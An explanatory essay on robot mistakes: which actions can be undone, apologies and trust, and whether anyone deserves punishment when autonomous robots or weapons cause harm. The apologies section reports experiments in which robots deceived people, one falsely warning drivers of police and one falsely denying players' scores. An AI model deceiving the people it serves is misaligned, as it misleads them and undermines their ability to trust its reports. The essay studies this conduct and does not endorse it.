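The 90.7% figure is high partly because "recovery" includes trying again and handing over to a person, so it doesn't mean that the robot corrected nine out of ten mistakes. A rollback is also limited, because it returns the robot to a safe state but may not reverse its effects on the room. Qin and colleagues list dropped objects, collisions and excessive force among the things a robot can't undo.

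Whether a robot can reverse an action depends on what has happened in the meantime:

| Action | Attempted reversal | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a box | Put it back | Nothing, if the box is undamaged |
| Opening the front door | Close it | A confused resident has already walked out |
| Spilling hot tea on someone | Wipe it up | The burn |
| Driving onto a man's foot | Drive back off | A worse injury, if the wheel crosses the foot again |
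| Handing over the wrong tablets | Take them back | The effects of any he has swallowed |
| Releasing an unguided bomb | None | Everything the bomb does |

A robot can reverse a wrong action most easily before anyone has reacted to it or been harmed by it. A robot that hands a man the wrong tablets can fully undo the mistake by taking them back, but once he has swallowed them he needs a doctor.

The labels may be more useful before an action than after it. A designer could require stronger evidence, or a person's approval, for anything the robot can't reverse. Qin and colleagues' layer can already require approval for risky skills. It blocked every unapproved request in their simulation, though a random number generator stood in for the human approver.

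### Apologies and trust

A robot can also respond to a mistake by apologising. In an experiment published in 2023, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. Depending on the group, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After repeated mistakes, none of the four responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials were consistently the least effective.

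The participants' wariness was reasonable, since the robot had kept making mistakes, but people don't always judge so well. In 2023 Kantwon Rogers and two colleagues at Georgia Tech reported an experiment in which people used a driving simulator to take a friend to hospital. A robot assistant falsely warned them of police ahead to keep them from speeding. After they learned of the lie, the robot gave one of several responses. None fully restored trust, but a bare "I'm sorry" worked better than apologies that admitted the deception.

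People may also trust a robot without good reason. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues, including Arkin's co-author Alan Wagner, filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, even though half of them had just seen it guide people badly and it had not apologised.

Moral repair concerns what somebody is owed for what the robot has already done, which is a separate question from whether people trust what it will do next. The woman with the dislocated shoulder might receive treatment, compensation and a sincere apology from the nursing home, and still refuse to let the robot near her. Her neighbours, who were not harmed, might be happy to use it again within days. If the manager looked only at how willingly residents used the robot, he could conclude that he had solved the problem without paying her anything.

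A sincere apology admits fault and commits the speaker to doing something about it. A robot can produce the words, but it has no money and can't change its owner's policies. Unless the owner commits to acting on the apology, it mainly helps to get people using the robot again.

### Whether anyone deserves punishment

In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow sees serious problems with trying anyone for the robot's decision. The programmers could not predict what a machine that learns from experience would do. The officer who sent the robot could not control its choice. The machine can't suffer, so it is hard to see what punishing it would mean.

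Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a problem that Matthias had already discussed in 2004. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay that the online magazine The Gradient published, puts the objection to autonomous weapons in three steps:

1. In some settings, including war, it is unjust not to punish those who commit grave wrongs.
2. If people use autonomous robots in these settings, nobody will deserve punishment for the harm the robots cause.
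3. Using the robots there is therefore unjust.

As Cogley explains, the philosopher John Danaher thinks people naturally want wrongdoers to get what they deserve, but that robots won't seem to deserve anything. He worries that the frustrated public might then turn on a programmer or manufacturer who did nothing wrong.

Cogley answers that people may be quite willing to blame the robot. He mentions that medieval people executed pigs for murder, and he cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find at least seven items, and Robovie insisted that each had found only five, although all had found more than seven. Afterwards, 65% of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable.

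These examples show that people can want to punish almost anything. They may ease Danaher's worry about frustration, but they strengthen his worry about scapegoats, because nobody now thinks the pigs deserved punishment.

Cogley thinks future military robots could be blameworthy if engineers gave them "machine guilt". Such a robot would need to represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and use both to change how it judged its possible actions. It would also have to respond to human criticism. Arkin's adaptor is only a rudimentary precursor, because it does not change how the robot judges its actions. Cogley accepts that robots with machine guilt are a long way off.

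Cogley thinks that whether people would then have reason to punish the robot depends on why they punish one another. If the purpose is to reform offenders, punishing a robot amounts to correcting its software, which engineers can do without a trial. If the purpose is to make offenders suffer as they deserve, punishment can't work on the robots Cogley describes, because he supposes that they feel no pain. A court could still condemn the robot in public, but the families of the dead soldiers might reasonably prefer to see a general put on trial.

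The objection is most open to dispute at its second step, which depends heavily on the robot. Sparrow's imagined weapon acts on beliefs and values that it has partly formed for itself, whereas people write the rules for Arkin's drone, set its thresholds and accept responsibility before it takes off. If the drone bombs surrendering soldiers because its rules don't cover surrender, investigators can ask who left that rule out. They may find that a dozen people each made a small and fairly understandable mistake. Blame would then be hard to divide, but there would still be people to hold responsible.

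The responsibility gap is wider for robots that rely on learned models, because nobody wrote the step that failed. But someone still decided to use the robot in that setting with the amount of testing it had received.

Danaher himself considers one practical answer, strict liability. Commanders who ordered the use of a robot would be answerable for any improper harm it caused, even if they had taken every reasonable care. Cogley adds that this could encourage armies to use such robots more cautiously. The same principle could make a nursing home compensate the woman for her injured shoulder without a long argument about who was at fault.

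Strict liability is more convincing as a way to compensate people than as a way to punish. It is fair to ask an organisation that profits from a robot to pay for the damage the robot does. Sending a careful officer to prison for a robot's decision that she could neither predict nor prevent would give the public someone to blame, but she would be the kind of scapegoat Danaher fears.
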